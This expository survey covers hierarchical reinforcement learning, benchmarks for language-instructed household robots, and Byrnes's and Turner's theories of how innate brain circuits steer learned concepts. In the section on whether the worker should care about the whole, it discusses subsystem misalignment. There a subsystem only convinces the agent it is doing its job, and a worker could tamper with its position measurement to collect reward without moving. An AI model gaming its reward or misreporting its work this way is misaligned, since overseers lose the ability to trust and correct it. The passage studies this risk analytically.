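The guarantee is weak unless ε is tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, an ε of 0.01 gives a maximum loss of 198. The best and worst possible totals are 200 apart, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. At an ε of 0.0001, the maximum loss is about 2. The actual loss may be much smaller than these maximums. Nachum and colleagues extended the result to commands that last several steps and derived a training method from it. The method learns a format that predicts the consequences of the worker's actions.

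They compared the learned format with one that used the robot's true coordinates, which suit these tasks well. Outside the simplest environments, only their method performed nearly as well as the true coordinates. Most of the alternatives, which included raw observations and a format learned from the task reward alone, made no progress. When the ant had to push a small block through a maze, the learned format responded more strongly to the block's position than to the ant's, which makes sense because the reward depended mainly on the block.

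When a robot fails to reach its target, a poor goal format and a poor worker look the same from outside. A worker that lacks practice can improve under the existing commands, but if the goal format leaves out north and south, it needs a new dimension before the manager or the worker can improve.

### Where the benefit comes from

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested whether commands make a task easier to learn, as these successes suggest, and mostly rejected that explanation. They list four possible benefits: long-lasting commands could speed up learning or exploration, and so could meaningful ones, such as "go to this point" instead of "turn this joint".

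To separate learning from exploration, they ran an ordinary single-level learner in parallel with HIRO and drew 30 percent of its training data from HIRO's experience. This "shadow" learner chose joint movements directly instead of issuing commands. A learner of this kind had made almost no progress on its own. With HIRO's experience, it did about as well as HIRO on three of four tasks and slightly worse in the maze, though it had to credit each action with the rewards of the next few steps instead of only the next one.

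They then removed the manager. In one test, the program picked one of two single-level policies at regular intervals to control the ant. One policy pursued the task's reward, and the other, picked one time in five, headed for randomly chosen places. This setup matched HIRO on all but one task.

On these tasks, the main benefit of hierarchy was better exploration. An ant that moves its joints at random stays close to where it started, whereas heading for a random place for a while takes it somewhere new. Whether a manager had chosen that place wisely mattered much less. Dayan and Hinton had also credited exploration for the later speed of their feudal system.

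The result applies to a small set of tasks with the ant, and to a few designs with a goal format fixed in advance. Nachum and colleagues didn't test whether a trained worker helps with new tasks, where one would most expect a reusable set of commands to help. FeUdal Networks suggests that it might. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the system on Atari games with every action repeated four times, then continued training without the repetition. The transferred system did better than one that started from scratch. But they transferred both the manager and the worker, so the test doesn't show that a manager can simply be given a new worker.

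### Choosing commands the worker can carry out

Suppose the ant pushes a block the wrong way and obstructs its own path. Either the manager picked a bad subgoal or the worker carried out a good one badly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes telling these apart as a second credit problem, on top of the usual one of finding which step led to the reward.

One response is to make the manager account for what the worker can do. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) gives the manager extra reward for choosing subgoals with predictable results. In the paper's example, the manager can send the worker through a narrow doorway or to a nearby hallway junction. The worker can reach both but reaches the junction more reliably, so the manager should prefer it. To measure reliability, a separate network trained on past attempts predicts where the worker will end up after each command.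 The more widely the predicted end points scatter, the larger the penalty.

A manager with this incentive might choose safe subgoals that don't advance the task. Srivastava and Jerath try to prevent this by rewarding the manager only for changes in predictability from one command to the next. These rewards largely cancel out over a whole episode, so in theory they don't change which policy is best for the task.

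They compared S3 with HIRO and with HRAC, the method S3 builds on. HRAC limits the manager to subgoals that the worker can reach within a few steps. The table shows the average success rate over five runs of five million steps each.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into a chasm and cross | 37% | 6% | 0% |
| Push a block out of the way | 19% | 13% | 18% |
| Walk through the maze | 83% | 79% | 83% |

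Only the chasm task shows a clear gain. The results for pushing a block out of the way vary so much between runs that the differences mean little. (HIRO's paper reports 66 percent on the chasm task, but for the best policy found in twice as many steps, so the two figures are not comparable.) The pattern does fit the explanation, since a small error at the chasm can leave the block permanently in the wrong place, while in the maze the worker can usually recover.

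Srivastava and Jerath also varied how many steps the worker took between commands in the maze. A new command every ten steps worked best. Intervals of five steps made too little use of the worker's skill, and learning became unstable at intervals of 50 steps or more. The right amount of delegation therefore depended on how far ahead the worker's behaviour was predictable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests dropping the fixed interval and letting events such as a low battery or a shrinking safety margin trigger a new command.

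*SCOPE* (2025) applies a similar check to tasks in text environments. Its manager first learns to reproduce example sequences of subgoals, then practises with a model that tests whether a proposed subgoal is achievable within a set number of steps. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) instead changes the worker, which learns by imitating behaviour labelled with goals, and only the choice of goal depends on reward. The paper presents feudal learning as a sensible starting point when the two levels are clearly separate, as they are in its setting, which has a fixed set of goals.

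### Should the worker care about the whole?

Reward hiding makes the worker responsible only for carrying out its orders. Marvin Minsky examines this choice in *Local Responsibility*, a section of *The Society of Mind*. Alice, who owns a wholesale store, asks her manager Bill to increase sales, and Bill tells the salesman Charles to sell more radios. Charles brings in a large, profitable order, but radios are in short supply and the store can't deliver. Alice can fairly blame Bill, who should have checked the stock, but it is less clear whether Charles deserves a reward.

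Under Minsky's local scheme, Bill rewards Charles for doing what he was asked, which is also Dayan and Hinton's rule. This scheme is easy to implement because it depends only on the relation between a subordinate and the overseer directly above, and it lets every part of a system practise its job at the same time. Under the global scheme, Charles gets no reward because the store gained nothing, so he may learn to check the stock himself. But the system has to trace which actions contributed to the final result, and subordinates often learn nothing from what they do. Minsky thinks global reward suits situations where mistakes are very dangerous or where there is plenty of time.

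FeUdal Networks gives the worker the game's reward plus a weighted reward for obeying the manager. When Vezhnevets and colleagues removed the game's reward from the worker, as strict reward hiding requires, the system still beat their other altered versions but did worse than the full one. On two games, scores rose with the weight on obedience, while on others a lower weight could be better. These results are some evidence against complete reward hiding, at least for a worker that can observe the game for itself, but they give no sign of a single best weight.

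Local reward also makes it hard to judge a subordinate's work. For example, a robot might have a small planning program whose job is to get a block into the gripper, and the program might plan to switch on a lamp and then grip the block. This plan is wasteful if a higher level penalizes extra steps, but good if the higher level needs the lamp on anyway. The program was given only the goal "block in gripper", which its plan meets in both cases. Someone who looked only at the program and its goal could not tell whether the program needs fixing.

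The gap between a subordinate's goal and the overseer's can become dangerous when the subordinate is more capable. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this in *Embedded Agency* (2019) as the problem of subsystem alignment, which is how to keep the parts of an agent from working against the whole. Their example is a house-building agent with a subsystem that cares only about stairs. The subsystem should care about stairs as part of a house, but its goal has to be smaller than "build a good house", or there would be no point in splitting up the work. The agent also has to get the subsystem to build the stairs, and not merely convince the rest of the agent that it is building them, without giving the subsystem all of the agent's goals.

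HIRO shows how the second failure could arise. Its worker's reward depends on a measurement of the robot's position, so a worker that could alter the measurement could earn the maximum reward without moving. HIRO's worker cannot do this because it controls only the joints of a simulated ant, but the reward formula would not penalize it for doing so.

Passing the whole goal down would remove the gap, and Dayan and Hinton point out that a sub-manager with information about the higher task could sometimes usefully bypass its manager. But if every sub-manager had all the information, each would face a problem as large as the original. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that alignment may not be so hard for subsystems that people design completely, or for subgoals that an agent sets explicitly. They worry more about subsystems that emerge from a search for whatever works, because such a subsystem's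 objective may only resemble the intended one.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead distinguishes between parts that an overseer can reconfigure and parts with some autonomy. An agent can choose its own subgoals and set up its own subsystems, although choosing them well is already difficult. But if another agent runs a subsystem, the first agent can't simply change the other's goals.

Some AI safety researchers argue that we lack a good mathematical formalism for hierarchical agency, their term for agents made of other agents, such as a company with its departments or a state with its citizens. Game theory describes both conflict and cooperation mathematically, but its models usually put all players on one level. The researchers want a theory that represents a company and its employees as the same kind of mathematical object and allows each level to have beliefs and goals about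 the others. Feudal learning does part of this, because nearly every manager in Dayan and Hinton's maze is the same kind of learner, with a superior and a subordinate. But each manager determines the entire reward of the one below, so the model cannot represent an employee who already has interests of their own.

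## Household robots given a destination or a route

HIRO's manager set goals as coordinates. People instruct household robots in words, and they can either name an object on the other side of the house or describe the way to it. Researchers can measure the difference with several benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing and comparing systems). Most of the robots in these benchmarks exist only in simulation, where they receive camera images and choose movements.

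### Two kinds of instruction for the same buildings

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room, a benchmark built from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. The photographs are about 2.25 metres apart, and the robot "moves" by switching to a neighbouring one. Crowd workers looked at paths of about ten metres and wrote directions for them, averaging 29 words. In one example, the robot must go up the stairs, turn right, pass the bathroom and stop beside the bed. An attempt succeeds if the robot chooses to stop within three metres of the end point.

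The benchmark in *REVERIE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same buildings but a different kind of instruction. Workers saw an object at the end of a path and wrote a command about it, such as to fold the towel in the bathroom with the fishing theme. The robot has to find the towel, which is out of sight at the start, and identify it among the objects around it, but doesn't have to fold it. Qi and colleagues compare this with sending a ten-year-old for a cushion in an unfamiliar house. The child knows that cushions are usually on couches, couches are in lounges, and hallways often lead to lounges, so the child can work backwards from "cushion" to a direction to walk in.

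The table shows how often the same systems stopped in the right place in buildings they had not been trained in. It combines results from Anderson and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and *Think Global, Act Local* (2022), which introduced the DUET system.

| | Room-to-Room (route) | REVERIE (object) | REVERIE as a share of Room-to-Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Room-to-Room model | 20.4% | 4.0% | 20% |
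| HAMT | 63% | 30.4% | 48% |
| DUET | 69% | 52.5% | 76% |
| Humans | 86.4% | 81.5% | 94% |

Every system did worse without a route, but the gap narrowed as the systems improved. HAMT stores the sequence of images so far and chooses among neighbouring places. As it moves, DUET maps the places it has visited and those it has only seen from a distance. At each step it scores all the unvisited places on the map, so it can go back to a doorway it passed several rooms ago. DUET beat HAMT by 6 points when given a route and by 22 points when given an object to find. The two systems differ in other ways too, but it makes sense that a map helps most when the instructions don't describe the route. *Learning from Unlabeled 3D Environments for Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022) notes that DUET won the 2021 REVERIE challenge.

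Some of the remaining failures come from a poor test of success. A version of DUET that used only the coarse map came close enough to the object in 46 percent of attempts but stopped there in only 37 percent. A version that looked only at its immediate surroundings was much better at stopping once it was close, but it got there in only 31 percent of attempts. The full system, which combines the two, succeeded in 47 percent. (These figures come from a separate set of buildings that the researchers used during development.)

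Qi and colleagues report a much steeper drop for an earlier method, FAST-Short, from 43 percent on Room-to-Room to 6 percent on REVERIE. These scores give less credit for a success the longer the robot's path is, and a robot that has to search can hardly avoid detours. People also took detours, walking 11.9 metres on average with directions where the shortest path was 9.9. When they had to look for an object, they walked 21.2 metres where the shortest path was 9.4.

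Other differences between the benchmarks limit the comparison:

- The instructions overlap in kind. Some REVERIE commands include a bit of route, such as "to the right at the end of the hall", and Room-to-Room directions often describe the destination.
- REVERIE has fewer instructions for training, about 10,500 against 14,000.
- The full REVERIE task includes picking out the object, which DUET managed in only 32 percent of attempts. This is partly a problem of recognition. When Qi and colleagues placed a system directly at the right spot, it chose the right object 49 percent of the time, against 91 percent for humans.

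A cleaner test would give one robot the same task in both forms.

### The same chore as a goal and as a list of steps

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark that can test household robots with either a goal or step-by-step instructions. A planning program with complete information about each simulated room carried out about 8,000 household tasks, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. Crowd workers watched videos of the tasks and wrote a one-line goal for each, plus an instruction for every stage, such as walking to the coffee maker on the right. The robot can move and turn, and it can pick up, put down, open, close and slice objects and switch them on or off. Some mistakes are permanent, since a robot that slices the only apple can no longer put a whole one in the fridge.

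Shridhar and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrations, then trained it again with part of the language removed. The table shows the share of tasks it completed.

| Instruction | Rooms from training | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Goal only | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Steps only | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Goal and steps | 2.1% | 0.5% |

People who controlled the robot with a keyboard and mouse completed 91 percent of a sample of the tasks in new rooms.

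In familiar rooms, the steps clearly helped. The network completed about 41 of 1,533 tasks with the steps alone, and one or two with the goal alone. Giving it only the goal worked no better than giving it no instructions, and adding the goal to the steps didn't help. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that the network didn't use the goal to plan. In new rooms, the success rates of 0.2 and 0.5 percent correspond to about three and eight tasks, too few to say much about either kind of instruction.

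Even step-by-step instructions helped little, because the network often failed to carry them out. Shridhar and colleagues tested single stages by replaying the demonstration up to that point. Their best version, which also tracked its own progress, scored an average of 68 percent per stage in familiar rooms and 46 percent in new ones. It was good at heating things, since microwaves look much alike, and bad at finding its way to an object. A task has 7.5 stages on average. If each stage succeeded or failed independently, the chance of completing all of them would be about 6 percent in familiar rooms (0.68 to the power of 7.5) and 0.3 percent in new ones. This version actually completed 4.0 and 0.4 percent of tasks. The match is partly luck, because the stage scores include a penalty for detours and come from a different set of tasks, but it illustrates why detailed instructions are of little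 use to a subordinate that can't reliably carry out the individual steps.

### A map and a guess about where things are

Two years later, Min, Chaplot and colleagues (2021), in *FILM*, split the job into parts instead of training one network to do everything. Their system, FILM, handles a goal such as "put a clean knife on the counter" like this:

1. A language program sorts the goal into one of ALFRED's seven types of task and picks out the objects. It then fills in a template for that type: pick up the knife, put it in the sink, turn the tap on, turn it off, pick up the knife, put it on the counter.
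2. At every step, FILM estimates from the camera image how far away things are and what they are. It enters them on a floor plan of 240 by 240 squares, each five centimetres wide. The plan has separate layers for obstacles, for explored areas and for each kind of object.
3. If the knife isn't on the plan yet, another program guesses where it might be from the position of the large furniture. It learned from rooms in which the true positions were available. For a bowl, for example, it spreads its guess over the furniture that could have a bowl on it. FILM heads for a place drawn from this guess and draws a new one every 25 steps until it finds the object.
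4. A fixed path-finding method chooses the movements towards the target, and FILM then carries out the required action.

The results in new rooms were much better than the original network's. Other researchers also tested HiTUT, an earlier system, with and without the steps.

| | Goal only | Goal and steps |
|---|---|---|
| HiTUT | 11.1% | 13.9% |
| FILM without the guess | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| FILM | 24.5% | 26.5% |

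Given only the goal, FILM did better than every earlier system given both the goal and the steps, the best of which reached 15.4 percent. Adding the steps raised FILM's score by just two percentage points. This experiment is not enough to show that a map can replace detailed instruction.

The main problem is that FILM could hardly use the steps, because Min and colleagues fed them only to the language program that identifies the type of task and the objects. An instruction to walk to the coffee maker on the right might help that program recognise that the task involves a coffee maker, but "on the right" has no effect on where FILM goes. The two points therefore measure how much the steps help FILM understand the goal, and the value of the directions remains untested.

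FILM also received detailed instructions through its templates, which list what to do with a dirty knife. Min and colleagues could write them by hand in less than 20 minutes because ALFRED has only seven types of task. A household with hundreds of kinds of chores would need either many more templates or a program that can work out the steps itself. A version of FILM without templates still succeeded in 18.0 percent of development tasks in new rooms, compared with 20.1 percent with them.

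The map does replace knowledge of the layout, at least for things the camera can detect. In 26 percent of the failures in new rooms, FILM didn't find the object it needed, and in another 16 percent the object was inside a closed cupboard or drawer, which FILM never opens to look. Telling FILM "the knife is in the drawer next to the sink" could in principle have prevented many of these failures, if FILM had been able to use the sentence. Better vision would help even more. When Min and colleagues supplied the correct distances and object labels, success in new rooms rose from 20 to 55 percent.

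Guessing where objects were had mixed effects. In large rooms, it raised the share of tasks in which FILM found the first object from 74 to 80 percent. It raised the success rate on cleaning tasks from 14 to 34 percent, largely because it led the robot towards sinks that are hard to recognise from afar. On all other types of task combined, the success rate fell from 20 to 18 percent.

*DANLI*, a 2022 system by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, works out more of the steps for itself. It was tested on TEACh, a benchmark that gives the robot a conversation with a person who knows the house. The conversation mixes goals with detailed instructions. A language model predicts the subgoals, and a planning program finds the actions for each. Such planners normally fail if a plan needs something whose location is unknown, as the nursery-school program did without a phone book. DANLI instead assumes that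 the missing object exists and adds a search to the plan, so fetching a mug becomes "search for a mug, go to it, pick it up". If it can't put something down because the surface is full, it adds the subgoal of clearing the surface. DANLI completed 16.7 percent of the tasks in new rooms, compared with 7 to 12 percent for systems that chose each action without a map or an explicit plan. Programmers still had to write the rules for recovering from failed actions.

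### Multiplying what is useful by what is possible

A large language model can also supply the recipe. It has picked up from text how people deal with a spilled drink, but it has no information about the particular robot or kitchen, so it might suggest a vacuum cleaner that isn't there. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this in SayCan, a system for a real robot with one arm. The robot has a list of short skills, each with a description such as "pick up the sponge". SayCan scores every skill in two ways:

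- The language model estimates how likely the description is as the next step, given the person's request and the steps so far.
- A value function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from where the robot is now. It learned this by trial and error, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

SayCan multiplies the two numbers and carries out the skill with the highest product. It then adds that skill to the list of steps and scores all the skills again, until "done" has the highest score.

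Suppose a person says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?", and there is no sponge in view.

| Skill | Useful | Possible now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

If the robot used only the language model's scores, it would try to pick up the sponge and close its gripper on air. With only the value function's scores, it would go to the table. Multiplying the two scores ranks finding a sponge first. Once a sponge is in view, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.80 for usefulness and 0.85 for possibility, and the product of 0.68 would make it the next step.

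SayCan gets the order right without backchaining. It has no rule that picking something up requires finding it first, and it plans only one step ahead. As a result, it can choose an easy but pointless skill when every useful one is blocked. If no sponge could be found and the value function reflected this, the robot in the example would go to the table.

Ahn and colleagues tried 101 requests in a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been developed, and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged each attempt, and two had to agree that it was a success.

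| | Right plan | Task carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |

The plans were almost as good in the real kitchen, but the robot more often failed to carry them out. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for opening and closing a drawer, all 21 plans were right, but the robot completed a third of them.

Without the value function, the share of right plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84 to 67 percent. The largest drop, from 64 to 18 percent, was for requests that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings. Ahn and colleagues also removed the language model and gave each request directly to the program that controls the arm. The program completed none of the 101 tasks. It could carry out skills but, much like the delivery robot's steering layer, it couldn't use a goal unless something else had already broken it into steps.

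SayCan received fifteen loosely worded requests, such as "restock the rice chips on the far counter", and fifteen that said the same thing plainly, with "move" instead of "restock". It planned all of the loose requests correctly and 14 of the plain ones, so plainer wording made no measurable difference for this language model. It could also infer some unstated requirements. When a person had just worked out and wanted a drink and a snack, the robot brought water and an apple. But it had trouble with a request for a snack that wasn't an apple, and on long tasks it often stopped after bringing the first of two objects.

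SayCan's task was easier than REVERIE's in one respect, because the robot had the positions of the two counters, the table, the bin and the user from the start. The results are evidence that a robot can work from a goal in a kitchen when it already has the layout, but they are little evidence that it could do so in an unfamiliar house.

### What has changed since 2022

All of these success rates are at least four years old, and language models have improved greatly since then. Ahn and colleagues found that better language models improve robots' performance. When they used a weaker language model with the same robot and skills, the share of tasks carried out in the mock kitchen fell from 74 to 61 percent.

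Researchers still use ALFRED, but not always in its original form. *AgentSpec* (2026) uses seven of its tasks, one of each type, such as putting two pillows on the sofa or a heated apple in the fridge. The robot has 200 steps instead of 1,000, and it gets a list of the objects visible within 1.5 metres along with the camera images. That list removes much of the difficulty FILM had, since correct object labels alone raised FILM's success in new rooms from 20 to 29 percent. With only seven tasks, a single failure changes the score by 14 points. A result on this test can't be compared with FILM's 24.5 percent, and it can't show whether the robot would have done better with directions.

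It is therefore still unclear whether the gap between goal and route has closed. Finding out would require testing a current system on the same tasks with the goal alone, the steps alone, and both, while letting the directions influence where the robot goes.

Part of the gap will probably remain however good the language model is. A robot can infer from general knowledge that knives are usually in the kitchen, but not which drawer a particular family keeps them in.

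## How the brain's innate circuits steer a part that learns

A household robot told to "find a knife" already has a category for knives, because programmers or a language model supplied one. But genes can't give a newborn animal the goal of having many descendants, because it has no concepts yet for representing that goal. It forms its own concepts over the following months and years, and the innate circuits that reward and punish it can't read them directly.

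Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, presents a theory of motivation built around this problem in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts he last revised in January 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a machine that can do everything human minds can.) In his account, the subordinate is the Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. It consists mainly of the cortex, along with the striatum, the cerebellum and some smaller areas. The overseer is the Steering Subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Most of its rules are innate.

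According to *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026), the Learning Subsystem's signals at first help the animal no more often than chance would, like the output of an artificial neural network with random settings. Genes determine much about the subsystem, including its learning rules, how fast different areas learn and which areas connect to which, but it has to acquire all its knowledge of the world.

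The Steering Subsystem works from birth and contains many specific rules. Byrnes compares them to the lines in a tax program that attach extra forms for companies in California or Texas. One rule produces goosebumps in the cold. When an animal is underfed, another makes it feel hungry, starts rewarding its cortex for getting food and lowers its fertility. The rewards differ between species. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn and a human's brainstem rewards high social status, so two similar learning algorithms acquire very different skills.

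### Why a mouse has two visual systems

A mouse that had to learn from experience to run away from hawks would probably be killed before it learned. Its brainstem therefore has a circuit that detects a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field, with a direct connection to a circuit for running away.

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026) explains why this detector can't be in the visual cortex. The visual cortex learns its patterns. One of them may correspond to expanding dark blobs, but the genes don't determine which neurons will represent it, so the genes can't specify a connection from those neurons to the running circuit. The detector has to be somewhere with a predictable layout, which in mammals is the superior colliculus, a second visual system in the brainstem.

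Taste and smell also have two processing systems each. Byrnes thinks a well-designed brain needs both, because innate reactions need detectors in fixed places, while learned reactions can respond to things evolution could never have prepared the brain for, such as the smell of one particular tree. The neuroscientist David Linden, by contrast, has cited this duplication as an example of clumsy design.

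### From a bite of cake to a plan

Byrnes's main example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, which he ate two years ago (hypothetically, he says) and has wanted again ever since. No gene refers to prinsesstårta, yet he ends up making plans to get one. In his account it happens like this:

1. Before the first bite, his cortex already has a concept of himself eating the cake. It built its world model by predicting what the senses would report next. This kind of learning doesn't depend on reward, because the next sensation shows whether the prediction was right.
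2. The taste signals go to both subsystems. In the brainstem, innate circuits respond to the taste and texture by releasing hormones, starting salivation and changing the heart rate. They also produce a strongly positive valence, Byrnes's term for the brain's overall signal of how good or bad the current thought is.
3. A set of learned predictors had forecast a much milder reaction. Byrnes calls them Thought Assessors. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, and each learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as salivation, crying or valence. The actual reaction corrects them.
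4. From then on, the thought of eating prinsesstårta is enough to make the predictors forecast a strong reaction.

The predictors can take input from any neuron in the world model, including those that represent abstract concepts. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how they learn which neurons are relevant. Suppose a predictor adds up one weight for each active concept, and after each meal changes those weights by half its error. The only concepts in the example are cake and porridge, and both weights start at zero. The brainstem's reaction is 8 to cake and 0 to porridge.

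| Meal | Predicted | Actual | Weight of "cake" afterwards | Weight of "Tuesday" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake on a Tuesday | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Porridge on a Tuesday | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Cake on a Friday | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Porridge on a Tuesday | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

With more meals, the weight of "cake" approaches 8 and the weight of "Tuesday" approaches 0. The rule works equally well whichever neurons come to represent cake, so the genes don't have to specify where those neurons are.

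The valence predictor then guides planning. It scores an idle thought about the cake slightly above neutral. A possible plan for getting some cake receives a higher score, and a decision to carry out the plan receives a higher one still. Thoughts with high valence persist and can control the muscles, while thoughts with negative valence give way to others. Byrnes's thoughts therefore tend to move from daydreaming towards phoning the bakery. The cortex works out the steps from its own world model, and the Steering Subsystem receives only the predictors' scores for each thought.

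Byrnes admits he has no rigorous model of this stage. A reader objected that vividly imagining the cake probably activates the concept of cake more than looking up a cash machine on a map does, although the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes rewrote the passage in the January 2026 revision and now assumes only that something in the cortex distinguishes workable plans from fantasies, and that the predictors learn early in life which more often comes before a real reward. Fantasies keep a little value because they sometimes turn into plans.

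The innate circuits can also interfere with a sensible plan. Suppose Byrnes feels sick while ordering a cake for next week. One predictor forecasts that the phone call will lead to eating. The Steering Subsystem combines this forecast with his present nausea and makes the call feel unpleasant. It has no representation of next week, when the nausea will be gone. He can still place the order if the valence predictor outweighs this reaction, or if he finds it rewarding to think of himself as someone who plans ahead.

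### Sugar and human flourishing

Sugar is easy for the brain to reward because the tongue detects it, the signal reaches the brainstem along a genetically specified route, and a simple circuit can turn that signal into reward. The same circuit works in newborns and adults, regardless of what they believe about food.

"Human flourishing" has no such signal. A wedding and a successful vaccination campaign may both be examples of it, but they share little that an innate circuit could detect in light or sound. If a brain forms the concept at all, it does so after years of learning, in neurons that nobody could have identified in advance. The same problem applies to everyday concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce, and to having many descendants, the outcome that natural selection favours most directly. An essay in Asterisk on Byrnes's theory adds that a reward for reproducing would come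 too late to teach a young animal anything.

Thought Assessors partly connect innate reactions to abstract concepts. Asterisk's example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The Steering Subsystem doesn't represent scientists or admiration, but a predictor that learned from simpler social situations can respond to the cortex's concepts of both.

Laughter may develop in a similar way. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or play-fighting. Researchers have found circuits for this in tickled rats. As a child grows up, a predictor could extend the reaction to social threats and confusion, and eventually to jokes.

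A designer could try the same method with human flourishing. Byrnes has sketched a version that he calls lousy but not hopeless. An AI watches many videos while people mark the moments that show flourishing. These marks train a predictor, and the AI is then rewarded according to how strongly each of its thoughts activates the predictor. Byrnes expects the predictor to respond mainly to the AI's concept of human flourishing, if it has one, and partly to related concepts such as happiness and love. One reader objected that nobody could tell whether the predictor would stay accurate as the AI became more capable, and Byrnes agreed.

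Every later bite of cake corrects the cake predictor, but after deployment the flourishing predictor would get no more corrections unless people kept marking examples. Those people would also have to understand the situations the AI was considering, which becomes harder as its plans become more complicated.

### Can genes point to a learned concept?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that genes can hardly ever refer to learned concepts. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) starts with a designer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the designer can't write a function that counts the trees in the AI's world model, because nobody can say yet which parts of the network will represent trees.

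Turner thinks the genome is in the same position with regard to the brain. It can specify a circuit that responds to cute faces, because the cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places, but it can't specify one that responds whenever someone thinks about death, family, status or cheating on a partner. If this is right, a fear of death or a desire for status must arise indirectly, from simple innate rewards and general learning rules.

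People who are blind from birth care about others like anyone else, even though their brains develop very different functional areas. Turner uses this case to answer the possible objection that a concept might form in roughly the same place in everyone. In blind people, the concept of a person probably forms somewhere else, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss it.

The argument leaves three possibilities:

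- The genome has found a way to refer to learned concepts, and AI designers could copy it.
- The genome has found a way that designers can't copy.
- The genome can't refer directly to most of the concepts that matter.

Turner favours the third. He originally gave less than a 4 percent chance that the genome has direct access to several interesting mental events. He raised this to 8 percent after talking with another researcher, Richard Ngo, then later lowered it to 3 percent, partly because of a 1950s critique of claims about innate behaviour. The critique traced the pecking of newly hatched chicks, supposedly an instinct, to movements they had already developed inside the egg.

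### Innate teachers for learned concepts

Several readers of Turner's post thought that genes could specify a learned concept indirectly, through a rough substitute for it. Their best example is imprinting, in which a young bird learns whom to follow. One commenter describes an innate circuit that detects something like a large, moving object that stays nearby, which for most chicks is a parent. While the chick follows it, the learning part of the brain forms a detailed concept of that animal, and the chick then relies on this concept rather than the crude detector. If a human or a glider is nearby at the critical time instead, the chick follows that.

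Human infants may learn about hands in a similar way. Asterisk describes a computer model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed in 2012. The model starts with a detector for events in which one object makes another move, and labels whatever caused the movement as a likely hand. Once it can recognise hands, it learns to judge the direction of a person's gaze, using a built-in assumption that eyes tend to look at hands. The designers had to supply only the detector for these events, a face detector and the assumption about eyes.

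Turner accepts that such mechanisms exist but says they don't refute his argument. A bird can see and hear its parent, so the genome never had to locate a hidden concept. He asks what substitute could lead a brain to the concept "someone is cheating me" reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats. The commenter who described imprinting suggests that anger begins with cruder triggers, citing people's anger at inanimate objects.

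Another reply is that a concept needs no separate connection to the innate circuits, because the cortex learned the concept partly to predict their effects. Animals had circuits for regulating hunger and fear long before they had a cortex. The cortex receives the results as bodily sensations and learns to predict them along with sights and sounds. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old fear response, so a brain that plans to avoid the response also plans to avoid such people. Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts.

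Genes could also, in principle, define a concept by examples. They might encode a handful of tree images in compressed form, and the mature brain could look for the neurons that respond most strongly to all of them. Death could be defined as whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other animals unable to act. Turner doesn't rule this out but considers it unlikely to work in practice. Another commenter pointed out that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and that it isn't a long sleep. People also have good reason to avoid dying because it would stop them from pursuing their other aims, so a fear of death doesn't require an innate link to the concept.

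Much of this dispute depends on what counts as direct access. Thought Assessors come close to defining a concept by examples, but the examples arrive during life, each time an innate reaction occurs. The genome specifies the reaction and the learning rule, and experience determines which concepts become attached to the reaction. This fits both Turner's claim that genes don't locate the concepts themselves and his critics' claim that genes can still influence which concepts matter to people. Phobias and fetishes don't settle the dispute, because attachments to unusual objects are likely under either view.

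*The heritability of human values* is a critique of the wider theory that Turner later developed with Quintin Pope. A commenter on it guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions.

### How much does the cortex start with?

Byrnes's account depends on the cortex having little innate content, which he treats as a hypothesis. Some of the evidence comes from newborns. If the cortex has to learn before it is useful, other parts of the brain must control whatever useful things a baby does at birth. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that the cortex doesn't yet control a newborn's eyes, face or limbs, but gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. Byrnes warns that such studies are hard to interpret. For example, researchers have argued for decades over whether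 newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, since they also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and music.

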